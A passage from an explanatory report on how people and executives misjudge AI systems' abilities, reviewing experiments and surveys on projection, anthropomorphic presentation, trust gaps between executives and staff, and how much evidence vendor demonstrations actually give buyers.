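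Dreyfuss and Raux prove a more general result that doesn't depend on this formula. If a firm projects completely, splitting the work between people and the AI system is never stable, barring exact ties, even when it would earn the most. Leaving everything to people is always stable, because the firm then never sees evidence that it should use the AI system. As the technology improves, the firm adopts it too late and then uses it for too much of the work.

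Real firms are unlikely to project this completely. A manager who sees the AI system get 66 per cent of easy work right, when staff used to get 78 per cent right, may give the work back to staff. The result describes the direction in which projection influences a firm's choices, and it needs evidence from people who make such choices.

### The black-box experiment

In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment on adoption, participants gave each of 60 maths problems, 30 easy for people and 30 hard, to either a randomly chosen person or an AI system. The success rates were those in the example above. After each choice, participants learned whether the person or system they had chosen solved the problem. At the end, each participant chose who should do ten more problems of each kind.

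The researchers presented the AI system to one group as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. They presented it to the other group as a "black box", which the instructions described in the passive voice and without human references. Of the 59 people with Morgan, 34 per cent chose it for both kinds of problem, compared with 15 per cent of the 58 people with the black box. The best choice was to use AI only for the hard problems, which 55 per cent of the Morgan group and 73 per cent of the black-box group did.

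These figures come from the second and smaller of two samples. Raux (2024), in *Dynamic AI Adoption under Anthropomorphic Beliefs*, had registered a plan for 150 to 160 people in each group, and predicted that the neutral "black box" presentation would reduce the use of AI for everything and increase the use of the best split. The first sample, of 309 people, supported only the first prediction. Many participants had misjudged which set of problems people found harder, so the researchers ran the experiment again and told participants which problems were grade-school level and which were high-school level. Both samples support the finding that the neutral presentation reduced blanket use of AI, but only the second, of 117 people, supports the finding that it led to better decisions.

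It is also unclear which part of the presentation mattered. The black box lacked a name, a human-like logo and simulated typing, but it may also have lacked the label "AI", since Raux's plan mentions participants who might "suspect" that the box was an AI. Before any results came in, participants also expected Morgan to solve 89 per cent of the easy problems and the black box 75 per cent. When Dreyfuss and Raux adjusted for these starting expectations, the gap in blanket use of AI remained about 20 percentage points, so lower expectations of the black box probably don't explain all of it.

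The Morgan group's mistake was also smaller than it sounds. After 60 decisions, they estimated, on average, that Morgan solved 71 per cent of easy problems and people solved 72 per cent. Someone who believes the two are about equal has little reason to split the work between them.

### What each mistake costs

Over-adoption means using AI for tasks that people do better, and under-adoption means not using it for tasks that it does better. The success rates in the experiment determine the expected loss from each over 60 problems.

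| Who does the work | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People do the easy ones, AI the hard ones | 23.4 | 19.8 | 43.2 |
| AI does everything | 19.8 | 19.8 | 39.6 |
| People do everything | 23.4 | 6.9 | 30.3 |

Over-adoption results in 3.6 fewer solved problems and under-adoption in 12.9 fewer, so the manager who refuses to use the AI system does much more damage than the one who uses it for everything. The two mistakes would be equally harmful only if each easy problem were worth about 3.6 times as much as a hard one. This can be true for an insurer, for example, which might lose more from sending a routine payment to the wrong bank account than from a poor first draft in a complicated dispute.

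Whether a firm should use AI for everything also depends on wages. In the table, paying people to do the 30 easy problems yields 3.6 more solutions. If that labour costs more than those solutions are worth, the firm does better to use AI for everything, and a critic who looked only at success rates would be wrong to call this over-adoption.

Dreyfuss and Raux chose these success rates because they would tempt people to over-adopt, so the experiment doesn't show which mistake is more common. If time and money allowed, Raux also planned to run a mirror-image version with easier problems, to test whether a human-like presentation also makes people more likely to reject AI entirely. The 2025 paper reports only the over-adoption version.

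### Strange mistakes

Dreyfuss and Raux studied how people come to reject a useful system, using Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and young children. Dewey chooses from a stock of answers that people have checked, so it usually fails by giving a good answer to the wrong question. When one parent asked for the best car seat, Dewey explained where in the car to install one. When another asked a similar question, it compared brands of baby food. Neither answer helps a parent choose a car seat, but the first is a mistake a person might make.

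The researchers built five such pairs from real conversations, using other parents' ratings to match the answers on usefulness but not on how understandable the mistake was. They then showed 905 people, nearly all of them parents or expecting or hoping to have a child, three good answers followed by two useless ones. Trust fell in both groups, but it fell 75 per cent more among those who saw the stranger mistakes than among those who saw the more understandable ones. At the end, 39 per cent of the group that saw the stranger mistakes asked for a link to the chatbot rather than to a collection of articles, compared with 49 per cent of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3 per cent used the chatbot, compared with 3.3 per cent of the other group, or roughly 6 people against 15.

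The paired answers were not perfectly matched for usefulness. In all five pairs, the stranger of the two answers had a slightly lower average usefulness rating, though no single difference was statistically significant and the researchers adjusted for usefulness in their analysis. Dewey was the same system in both groups and gave mostly useful answers, so the participants who lost more trust were not using a worse chatbot. The answer about baby food reduced trust even though it was as fluent as the rest.

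A strange mistake can still be a good reason for caution. If a claims system cites the rules on flood damage when it pays for a dented door, the officer should find out why, because the same fault may affect other claims. But human projection makes people more likely to make the mistake of assuming, without checking, that the system must be bad at everything.

Some evidence also counts against projection. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, a 2026 experiment, measured how much participants would bid to use an AI tool after seeing it make mistakes. Mistakes on easy tasks did not lower bids more than mistakes on hard ones, contrary to the researchers' prediction. But the difficulty of the failed tasks did change how well participants expected the tool to perform, so the bidding method may have hidden an effect. In an exploratory analysis, the effect of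 difficulty was concentrated among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI. Others may already have learned that these systems fail at unexpected tasks.

### When a more capable model does worse

If people choose a system's tasks by guessing what it can do, its usefulness depends partly on how easy it is to guess right. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) illustrates this with two imaginary models. The first can do only arithmetic. The second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good at everything, but a user who sees it solve a multivariable problem will probably trust it with all of mathematics.

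Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. The first model's user gives it only the arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. The second model's user gives it all 300 questions and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The second model has a higher error rate but gives twice as many right answers. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the second user would have been better off with the first, weaker model.

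To study how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues asked participants how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, showed them its response to another, and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 judgements across 79 kinds of task. In a pilot with randomly chosen pairs of questions, most people didn't change their estimate. For example, people learn nothing about a model's arithmetic from seeing it answer a question about a television comedy. The researchers used the judgements to train a small model to predict when people will change their minds, and it predicted a change more often after a wrong answer than after a right one.

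They then used this stand-in for human judgement to score eight real language models. A model scored high if the simulated users trusted its right answers and doubted its wrong ones. GPT-4 scored highest of the eight, at 0.569, with users who would rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong. It scored lowest, at 0.379, with cautious users who wanted 99 per cent confidence, for whom wrong answers counted 99 times as much as right ones.

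The claim that more capable models can do worse in practice comes from this reversal, which is fragile. The best score at the 99 per cent level was 0.392, only 0.013 higher. At that level, the score depends almost entirely on how much users doubt the wrong answers. The simulated users put the chance that a wrong answer was right at a little over 60 per cent, whichever model had produced it. A gap of about one percentage point, from 500 sampled pairs of questions, could be partly chance. No actual user decided where to deploy a model, and participants didn't know which model they were judging. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that people failed to anticipate the mistakes of both strong and weak models.

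### Predicting choices and reading track records

Many business decisions, such as how much an insurer should offer to settle a doubtful claim before it reaches court, have no correct answer to check against. An officer who hands such decisions to an AI agent needs to predict the agent's preferences as well as its accuracy.

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) had 300 people make nine economic choices, such as how much of a sum to bet or give to a stranger, and then predict what GPT-4o would choose for a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Individuals also expected GPT-4o to choose much as they had. By the same habit, officers using the same software would each expect it to be about as cautious or bold as they are. More frequent users of AI made no better predictions.

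These misjudgements can lead people to delegate too much, and sometimes an improvement in the system makes matters worse. In an invented example that follows the model of He and colleagues, the harm from a bad decision is the square of the error. A user's own rough guess does a harm of 100 on average, and studying the case properly would take more effort than avoiding that harm is worth. The AI system is always off by 22 units, but the user notices only half of this, expects a harm of 11 squared, or 121, and sensibly refuses to delegate. A new version is off by only 18 units. The user now expects a harm of 9 squared, or 81, delegates the decision, and suffers a harm of 18 squared, or 324. A fixed rule about what to delegate would have prevented the loss.

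A longer record of results should help people predict performance, provided that they read it sensibly. In *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025) recruited 900 people and analysed 810 after excluding the fastest and slowest. Participants saw 24 sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and decided after each sequence whether to count on the next outcome being a success. Everyone saw the same sequences, but the researchers told some participants that these were an AI model's stock-market predictions, some that they were a human forecaster's, and some that they were rolls of dice.

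Participants expected another success more often after a mostly successful sequence than after a mostly unsuccessful one. The difference was 61 percentage points for human forecasters, 56 for AI and 30 for dice. People inferred skill from a machine's record nearly as readily as from a person's. The five-point gap between human forecasters and AI was statistically significant in the researchers' regression but not in their simpler test, so it may not be real.

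The low figure for dice is odd, because past results were a better guide to the next one for dice than for guesses about share prices. A roll counted as a success if it beat a hidden threshold that stayed the same throughout a sequence, so six successes in eight suggested a low threshold and a good chance of another success. By contrast, six correct guesses in eight about whether a share will rise, based on five days of prices, are mostly luck. A director who sees an AI system make a run of good forecasts may likewise overestimate its skill.

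### Current models and firms

ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and it was unusual even at the time in that its success rate barely changed with how hard the problems were for people. On the same 414 problems, Google's Bard did noticeably worse as problems got harder for people, and GPT-4 solved so many that its results showed little pattern. The ChatGPT 3.5 result is therefore not a good reason to assume that human difficulty is irrelevant to what a system of late 2026 can do.

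*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) reports more recent evidence from workers' evaluations of AI on thousands of tasks from real jobs. The fitted success rate fell from 67 per cent for tasks that take a person about six minutes to 44 per cent for tasks that take about five days. Length is only a rough measure of difficulty, since some long tasks are just tedious. A manager who expected AI to do worse on longer tasks would have been right, but would probably have expected a larger drop than about a third for tasks that take several hundred times as long.

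The habit of projecting from a few examples will probably outlast these models, because it comes from people. It can easily mislead them, since a system that does well on one task may do badly on another. As models improve, people also see them succeed at more hard tasks, which gives them more successes to generalise from. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) warns that practitioners may take strong results on benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems, as a sign of similar gains on untested work. For example, a board that reads about an AI-written proof of a famous theorem learns that the system can do an extremely difficult task, but learns much less about how well it handles repair invoices.

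People can over-adopt AI even when they correctly forecast its performance. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) describes an experiment in which 54 per cent of participants used AI to find another word for "enjoy", and more than a fifth used it to work out what day comes two days after Monday. Almost none had predicted that they would. AI can do both tasks, but people can probably do them faster themselves.

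Unlike the participants in these experiments, firms can protect themselves by giving the decision to several people, keeping records and bringing in specialists. But firms often discover a wrong answer only months later, whereas people in the black-box experiment found out at once. None of these experiments studied executives choosing a system for a company, so the size of the effect in firms is unknown.

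An alternative to projection is to keep a separate success rate for each kind of work and draw no conclusions about one kind from another. Dreyfuss and Raux point out that this is slower. A firm that reasons this way has to start again with every new kind of claim, and may leave a good system idle while it does. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) proposes a middle course of measuring several distinct capabilities and comparing each with what a task demands, just as one can predict that an athlete who jumps two metres will fail at three. The paper also argues that a less accurate system can be easier to deploy than a more accurate one if its failures follow a pattern. If a claims system regularly misread handwriting but little else, the insurer could send the handwritten forms to a person.

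## How executives differ from other judges of AI

Most participants in these experiments were students, online volunteers or members of the public. Executives might judge AI systems better than these participants because they have years of practice at seeing through sales pitches. They might also judge worse, because they seldom do the work that the systems take over and so seldom see the mistakes. There is little direct evidence about executives, and most of it comes from surveys.

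### What executives say about trust

In August 2026, the workplace research and media company Charter surveyed 5,002 American office workers who use AI in their jobs, all at companies with at least 100 employees. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 32.8 per cent of the 503 executives said they trusted AI more than their own judgement, compared with 34.8 per cent of the 1,547 managers and 16.3 per cent of the 2,952 staff below them. Charter counted chief executives, other top officers, vice presidents, owners and founders as executives.

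The gap between executives and ordinary staff is far too large to be chance in samples of this size. The gap between executives and managers could be chance, since sampling error alone could move the executives' figure by about four points in either direction. Whatever raises trust among executives therefore seems to raise it about as much among managers. Age may explain part of the gap between executives and ordinary staff, since young workers seldom hold senior jobs. Batchelder (2026) notes in *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much* that Generation Z, the youngest workers, was more sceptical in the same survey.

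The answers are also hard to interpret. An insurance company's chief operating officer might trust AI over their own judgement when translating a Spanish repair invoice, but not when choosing a new head of claims. The answer also depends on people's opinion of themselves, so an executive could say yes out of either modesty or gullibility. And as Peck points out, Charter measured what people said about their trust, not whether they followed AI's advice in important decisions. What people say about AI doesn't always match whether they follow its advice, as happened with beliefs about consciousness in the experiment by Colombatto and colleagues.

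Several software companies have published surveys with similar results. TeamViewer, which sells remote-access software, compared executives with IT decision-makers (ITPro, *Execs are happy to let AI make decisions for them*). Foxit, which sells PDF software, compared them with end users (SalesTechStar, *Foxit’s Research Finds 89% of Executives Say AI Boosts Productivity*). Asana, which sells software for organising work, asked 300 executives and 700 office workers how well their companies use AI (Human Resources Director, *Leaders see AI success, workers see friction*, 2026).

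| Survey | What people reported | Executives | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | Trusting AI more than their own judgement | 32.8% | 16.3% of staff below manager level |
| TeamViewer | Trusting AI to make decisions without human oversight | More than 60% | About 40% of IT decision-makers |
| Foxit | High confidence in AI's output | 60% | About 33% of end users |
| Asana | Score out of 100 for their company's use of AI | 75.2 | 58.2 among office workers |

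The last three companies sell products to businesses that use AI, so they have a commercial interest in finding a gap between leaders and staff. The agreement between the surveys is some evidence that the gap exists, but no single figure deserves much weight.

In answering Asana's question, executives were also judging their own work, since they had usually chosen the company's AI strategy. The gap may also come from their distance from daily work. It was 11.6 points in organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees and 22.5 points in larger ones, where executives are further from that work. Sixty-one per cent of executives said that leaders could see fully how staff used AI from day to day, but only 36 per cent of workers agreed. An executive who hears mainly about successful pilot projects may reason well but from misleading examples.

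### How much executives use AI themselves

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) provide much better data on AI use in *Firm Data on AI*. They surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks helped recruit most of the executives, and those in the United States and Britain took part unpaid, which reduces the risk that impostors responded.

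In a typical working week, 28 per cent of the executives did not use AI, 41 per cent used it for up to an hour, 24 per cent for one to five hours, and 7 per cent for more than five. The widely repeated claim that 69 per cent of executives use AI for less than an hour a week is roughly right, but that figure includes the 28 per cent who don't use it at all. The researchers estimated an average of about 1.5 hours a week by counting the four answers as 0, 0.5, 3 and 7.5 hours.

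In a column on these results, Charter concludes that the people most accountable for AI are often the least experienced in using it. The figures only weakly support this. American executives and employees averaged nearly the same weekly use, at 1.7 and 1.8 hours. British executives averaged 1.4 hours and employees about two, but most of the British executives surveyed were finance directors, and chief executives used AI more than other senior executives did. The questions also differed, since the researchers asked American employees about generative AI in the previous week and executives about any AI in a typical week.

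Executives' use of AI was also rising quickly. The share of British executives who never used it fell from 45 to 25 per cent between early 2025 and the following winter. The survey is now about a year old, so use is probably higher today.

Using an AI system for an hour or two a week gives an executive little evidence of how well it will do other people's work. An insurer's chief operating officer may spend that time drafting emails and summarising reports, and never see the system handle a disputed claim. A claims handler who spends the same time checking the system's decisions against policy wording learns more about the errors that matter.

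The same executives made modest forecasts. Eighty-nine per cent said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity, measured as sales per employee, over the previous three years. On average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three, and 60 per cent expected no effect. These answers suggest that they did not think a chatbot could run a department. American executives expected a larger productivity gain than the average, at 2.3 per cent, while American employees expected 0.9 per cent. The American executives also expected AI to cut employment at their firms by 1.2 per cent, while the employees expected it to increase employment by 0.5 per cent.

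Yotzov and colleagues argue that executives are well placed to make such forecasts because they have predicted their own firms' sales and employment well in the past. In one of the paper's comparisons, each extra percentage point of forecast sales growth went with about half a point of actual growth, so the forecasts were informative but tended to be too extreme. Executives also had years of practice at forecasting sales, which they don't have with AI.

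### The Nvidia experiment

Only one experiment comes close to testing how a chatbot's answers affect executives' judgement. *Research*, a Harvard Business Review article by Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), reports that about 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes the procedure. Participants looked at a recent chart of the price, which had risen steeply, and privately forecast where it would be in a month. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the question with colleagues or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone, and everyone made a second forecast.

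Those who consulted ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the discussion group's proved more accurate. The ChatGPT group also became more likely to give a price with decimals, which the researchers took as a sign of overconfidence, and the discussion group became less likely to do so.

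The researchers assigned the groups at random, so the $7.31 difference between them probably comes from what they did between the two forecasts. But nobody in the experiment reconsidered their forecast without either ChatGPT or a discussion, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from each. Decimals are also an ambiguous sign of confidence, because somebody who copies $142.37 from a chatbot's calculation may be no surer of it than somebody who writes $140.

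The result on accuracy is weaker than the result on optimism, because it depends on where one share price went. The experiment collected hundreds of forecasts, but they all covered the same share over the same month, so they are closer to a single test of accuracy than to hundreds. Suppose that the first forecasts averaged $140, and that the second ones averaged $145.11 after ChatGPT and $137.80 after discussion. If the price ended at $135, the discussion group's average would be off by $2.80 and the ChatGPT group's by $10.11. If it ended at $150, the errors would be $12.20 and $4.89, and the ChatGPT group would be the more accurate one.

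Parra-Moyano and colleagues offer several explanations. ChatGPT may have extrapolated the upward trend without the unease that a person feels on seeing a price climb so high. Peers temper one another's extreme views because nobody wants to look naive. Access to a powerful tool may make people feel that they know everything. Finally, many executives were impressed by ChatGPT's detailed, confident answers and may have given them more weight than their own judgement. Only the last explanation concerns fluent language, and it is still a hypothesis because everyone who consulted ChatGPT got its usual prose, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the prose from that of the advice.

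Bad advice alone may explain the result. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025) asked language models to forecast short-term share returns from past returns and price charts in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* The models' forecasts were too optimistic and extended recent trends too far, although the returns on individual shares tend to reverse. An executive who gave such advice moderate weight would have raised their Nvidia forecast even if the advice had been only a number.

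An experiment could test the researchers' suggestion by giving some executives only the number and others the same number inside three confident paragraphs. The paragraphs might well have an effect, since longer explanations raised ordinary readers' trust in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. The experiment would also need participants who are not executives, because the Nvidia result alone doesn't show that executives are easier to sway than anyone else. The version of ChatGPT used in the Nvidia study had no current market data, which many systems can now look up.

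### Knowledge of AI

Executives may trust AI because they know little about how it works. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, studied the link between knowledge of AI and enthusiasm for it, mostly among consumers and students. They also asked 36 top executives at a major European insurance company which customers they would target for new AI products, and all 36 chose those who knew more about AI.

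People who knew more about AI tended to be less keen to use it. In one of the seven studies, 1,006 American adults took a 25-question test on AI, then said whether they would prefer a person or an AI system to do five tasks, such as designing a business plan or training new employees. Each additional correct answer was associated with a preference for AI about 0.1 points lower on a seven-point scale, or about one point lower for ten more correct answers. In another study, people who knew less about AI reported using it more over the previous six months.

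People who know less about AI don't seem to overestimate it. When 1,000 people rated how capable AI was of seven tasks, from composing a song to piloting a plane, those who knew less gave it slightly lower ratings. They were also more afraid of its effect on humanity, yet they were readier to adopt it.

Tully and colleagues explain this by awe. Somebody who doesn't know how a program can produce a funny story may think that this takes a sense of humour, and find it magical that a machine seems to have one. People with less knowledge agreed more with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and this agreement statistically accounted for part of their greater enthusiasm. The researchers did not experimentally change anyone's sense of magic, so the explanation rests on correlations. The American Marketing Association's *Those Who Know Less About AI Are More Likely to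 Adopt It* (2025), a summary for marketers, warns that advertising AI as magic may lead consumers to overestimate it. In these data, the people who found AI more magical because they knew less about it also thought it less capable, although such advertising could still have that effect.

The effect also depended on the task. In a final study of 1,006 people, those who knew less about AI had a stronger preference for using it on tasks that seem to require distinctly human qualities, such as humour or emotion. For tasks that people associate with logic or calculation, those who knew more were keener on AI. An insurance executive who knew little about AI and followed this pattern would be too eager to have it write letters to bereaved customers and too reluctant to have it add up repair invoices.

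The more knowledgeable people rated AI as more capable, and they may have done so because they were better informed. This is evidence against the simple explanation that ignorance makes people think highly of AI's abilities. It doesn't show how much executives know about AI, or whether the pattern holds when they spend a company's money.

### Trust, autonomy and delegation

Executives also trust some kinds of AI more than others. SAS, which sells data-analysis and AI software, commissioned a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) reports that three-quarters of them trusted generative AI, which produces text and images, while 66 per cent trusted AI agents. Lower trust in agents makes sense even if both kinds are equally accurate, because an executive can throw away a bad draft letter but may struggle to recover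 money that an agent has paid to the wrong supplier.

SAS's *Study* describes a survey from a year earlier that found the same order. Forty-eight per cent of respondents reported "complete trust" in generative AI, 33 per cent in agents and 18 per cent in traditional AI, such as a program that scores insurance claims for the risk of fraud. Respondents trusted traditional AI least, even though companies have often used such programs for years and know their error rates. One would expect this order if fluent language wins trust, but the survey can't establish the reason, because generative AI is also better known and more flexible, and respondents may have had different products in mind.

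Respondents to the more recent SAS survey also gave reasons why people overrode an AI system's decisions. The most common was that the system had not adequately explained how it reached its answer, which they gave more than twice as often as the answer being wrong. Asking for reasons is a good habit, but a wrong answer can also come with a fluent explanation. If decision-makers mainly override systems that explain their answers badly, they will less often override one that explains them well, whether or not its answers are better.

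Believing that an AI system is capable is also different from delegating work to it. In *Delegating to AI*, a Harvard Business School working paper from June 2026, Innessa Colaiacovo and Rembrand Koning studied 199 founders of North American technology start-ups. Buteau's summary reports that the firms had 16 employees on average and that two-thirds of them sold something that included generative AI. Founders whose firms used AI estimated, on average, that they would need 55 per cent more employees to produce the same work without it. The median estimate was 17 per cent and the most common was zero, so a minority with very high estimates pulled up the average.

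The founders then estimated how often AI could handle customer-service inquiries as well as a skilled person, and how likely they were to give such work to a person, to AI or to both together. The average likelihood was 74 per cent for a person working with AI, 42 per cent for a person alone and 39 per cent for AI alone. Founders who thought AI matched a skilled person on about half of inquiries still differed widely in their willingness to let it work alone. Colaiacovo and Koning also randomly assigned the founders to see optimistic or pessimistic information about AI's performance. Even afterwards, beliefs about performance explained less than half of the differences in willingness to delegate.

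Beliefs about AI's performance still affect founders' willingness to delegate to it. Compared with the pessimistic information, the optimistic information raised founders' estimates of AI's performance by about five percentage points and their willingness to delegate to AI alone by about four, a strong response to a small change in belief. These beliefs can still explain little of the difference between founders, who also vary in other ways, such as how much they fear losing a customer or want to keep an eye on the work. If the chief operating officer reacts as these founders did, a fluent demonstration that raises the officer's opinion of the system will also make the officer more willing to delegate to it. A cautious officer may still be too reluctant at the start for the demonstration to change the decision. However, the founders were answering a survey about customer service and may act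 differently in their own firms.

### Why executives might trust AI more

Anthropomorphism might be one reason for executives' greater trust in AI, but no published study appears to have measured how strongly executives anthropomorphize AI systems or compared them with their staff. In the closest experiment, managers, directors and executives assessed identical work labelled as coming from an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a person, which tests the effect of a label. Several other explanations could hold even if executives anthropomorphize AI no more than other people do.

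Brian Elliott, who co-wrote Charter's report, told Peck that executives are under pressure to answer many questions very quickly, and that AI lets them appear clever fast. Researchers quoted in the University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* similarly suggest that managers hand over too much of their thinking when they are very short of time. Time pressure plausibly explains heavy use of AI, but it explains trust less well, because a manager who takes a short cut may know that it is one. It also doesn't clearly set executives apart, since other workers, such as claims handlers with a backlog, are short of time too.

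Pressure from boards and investors is another possible explanation. According to Charter, half of chief executives fear for their jobs if they get their AI strategy wrong this year, and 74 per cent say they could lose them without measurable gains by the end of 2027. Chief executives in that position have good reason to buy AI systems and to sound confident about them. Yet the managers in Charter's survey, few of whom answer directly to investors, trusted AI as much as the executives did. Executives can pass pressure on to managers, so this finding doesn't rule out the explanation, but it makes pressure from investors unlikely to be the main cause.

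Elliott also suggested that executives and staff need different things from AI. It is "really good at giving you the executive summary", he said, but less good at the specific problem an employee faces today. If so, both groups could be right about how useful AI is for their own work. A chief operating officer who asks why renewals have fallen might get a sensible overview, while a claims handler who asks whether a customer's policy covers a burst pipe in an empty house might get an answer that overlooks a clause. This explanation fits Charter's figures well, because managers also work largely from summaries.

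Errors are also hardest to notice in summaries. A handler who opens the policy can find the missing clause, but an executive can't tell from a one-page overview what it left out. Elliott described technology executives who build a prototype with AI over a weekend and then expect their teams to quickly turn it into a working product. They have seen AI do the part that looks impressive, but not the slower work that follows.

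The executives may instead be right to trust AI as much as they do. By late 2026 the leading systems can draw on more knowledge of most subjects than any single manager can, and executives must often decide on matters outside their own expertise. A chief operating officer who trained as an accountant may be right to trust a good system's interpretation of a foreign liability law over a personal guess. The Nvidia forecasts are a poor argument against this because they involved an older system and a task that people also do badly. The gap in trust between executives and staff doesn't prove that executives trust AI too much, since it could equally mean that staff trust it too little.

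Charter's survey can't settle the matter because it didn't measure whether the AI systems or the executives were right more often. An executive could collect that evidence by writing down a decision before asking the system, recording every disagreement and checking later who was right. If the system was right in 30 of 40 disagreements about reserves for large claims, the executive would have good reason to trust it over their own judgement on those reserves.

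## Buying an AI system: demonstrations, vendor language and acceptance tests

An executive can keep that kind of record only for a system the company already uses. Before a purchase, most of the evidence comes from the seller: a demonstration, a product page, some benchmark scores and a few satisfied customers. The insurance company's chief operating officer, still impressed by the claims system, has asked the vendor for a contract and needs better evidence before signing it.

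### Demonstrations

Vendors demonstrate what their systems do best. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, similarly asked Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 for "the most impressive thing I can share with people". On its first attempt, the model produced a video with a twist ending, which Mollick compared to the work of a human expert. The video is good evidence that the model can do excellent creative work, but weaker evidence of its usual standard, since Mollick asked for its best. Mollick also thinks the model's remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. A buyer at a half-hour demonstration will also find them harder to notice.

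Even five correct answers in a demonstration are weak evidence that a system is reliable. Suppose the officer had drawn the five questions at random from the department's files, and an experienced claims handler had found every answer correct. A system that is right 55 per cent of the time would get all five right about once in 20 attempts, because 0.55 to the power of five is about 0.05. The usual 95 per cent standard rules out a success rate only if it would produce such a result less than once in 20 times. The officer could therefore rule out rates below about 55 per cent, but not a rate of 60 or 70 per cent. Ruling out every rate below 95 per cent would take 59 correct answers in a row, and ruling out every rate below 99 per cent would take 299.

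Most demonstrations are even weaker evidence, because the vendor picks the questions. Suppose the vendor tries ten questions beforehand and keeps five that the system answered well. Assuming the system can repeat any good answer, the chances of a perfect demonstration are as follows.

| True success rate | Five questions drawn at random | Five chosen from ten rehearsed |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1% | 37% |
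| 55% | 5% | 74% |
| 70% | 17% | 95% |
| 90% | 59% | over 99% |

A vendor whose system is right only 55 per cent of the time can therefore give a flawless demonstration about three times out of four. The officer can easily prevent this by bringing 20 randomly chosen closed claims that the vendor hasn't seen, and a handler who knows the correct outcome of each.

Some demonstrations also draw buyers' attention away from how well the system works. In a guest article for VentureBeat, Joy Liu, who has led business products at AI start-ups, describes showing a fashion brand its first AI assistant in November 2024. The assistant was Nora, an animated woman on a six-foot screen who waved and nodded. Liu had brought a checklist that included the accuracy of answers and the delay before each reply. The client ignored it and complained that Nora had no favourite handbag. Another of Liu's clients praised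 an attractive agent that worked less well than a plainer one.

These anecdotes come from somebody who sells such systems, and the client may have been right to care about personality. Users cared about it too when Liu's team tested it with them, and a greeter for a fashion brand needs some charm. A different client had delayed a launch over several versions of an avatar, but most people in tests couldn't tell them apart. In both cases Liu learned which features mattered by trying them on users. An insurer that did the same might find that customers like a warm claims assistant, but it would still have to check whether the assistant paid the right people.

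### What inexperienced CEOs look for

Executives may pay less attention to demonstrations than vendors hope. For *AI in enterprise management*, Maldonado-Canca, Cabrera-Sánchez and Casado-Molina surveyed 252 chief executives in Spain between August 2023 and May 2024. All of them said they had never used AI tools or introduced them in their firms. They rated AI on several scales and then rated how likely they were to buy it. The researchers estimated how strongly each rating was associated with the intention to buy, holding the other ratings constant.

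| What the CEOs rated | Association with intention to buy |
|---|---|
| Security | 0.447 |
| Value to the firm | 0.248 |
| Having the resources and support to use it | 0.147 |
| Fit with the firm's systems and goals | 0.129 |
| Costs and burdens | −0.125 |

The figures are in standard deviations, so a CEO who rated security one standard deviation higher than another did tended to have an intention to buy 0.447 standard deviations higher. Together the five ratings accounted for about 74 per cent of the variation in intention to buy. In a further analysis, hardly any CEOs who saw little value in AI were keen to buy it, whatever their other ratings.

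Those numbers are less conclusive than they look. All the ratings came from one questionnaire, so a CEO who already wanted to buy AI may have rated it secure and valuable for that reason. The answers to the security questions were almost identical, and the researchers suggest that CEOs regard a product as either secure or not. Fifty-eight per cent of the CEOs ran firms with fewer than ten workers, including some who worked alone. Nobody recorded what any of the CEOs later bought.

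The survey also had no questions about fluent answers or human-like design, so it doesn't show how much either contributes to a purchase. It does suggest how they might contribute. Maldonado-Canca and colleagues write that CEOs with no experience of AI often judge its value by how vendors present it, for example through projected returns and testimonials. They also cite earlier research in which presenting AI as a strategic advantage did more to win executives' commitment than technical demonstrations did. If that is right, the promised saving on the last slide may influence the officer more than the five good answers.

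A chatbot's fluency doesn't show whether customer data are safe or whether the system is worth its price, the two questions that mattered most to these CEOs. A chatbot can generate a well-written statement that the data are safe, but the statement contains no information about who can open the files. A CEO needs a security specialist to inspect the system, and a measurement of how much it saves to compare with its price.

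### Vendor language and specifications

Product pages mix statements that a buyer can check with statements that are true of almost any system. OpenAI says its model GPT-6 Astra "can take care of tedious tasks like filling out online forms" and can update customer records. The word "can" is accurate if the model succeeds once. The same page gives a score of 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer, at roughly 40 minutes per task. That figure is much more useful because it comes from a defined test and shows how far the model fell short of a perfect score, but an insurer can't use it to work out how often the model would enter the right policy number on the insurer's own forms.

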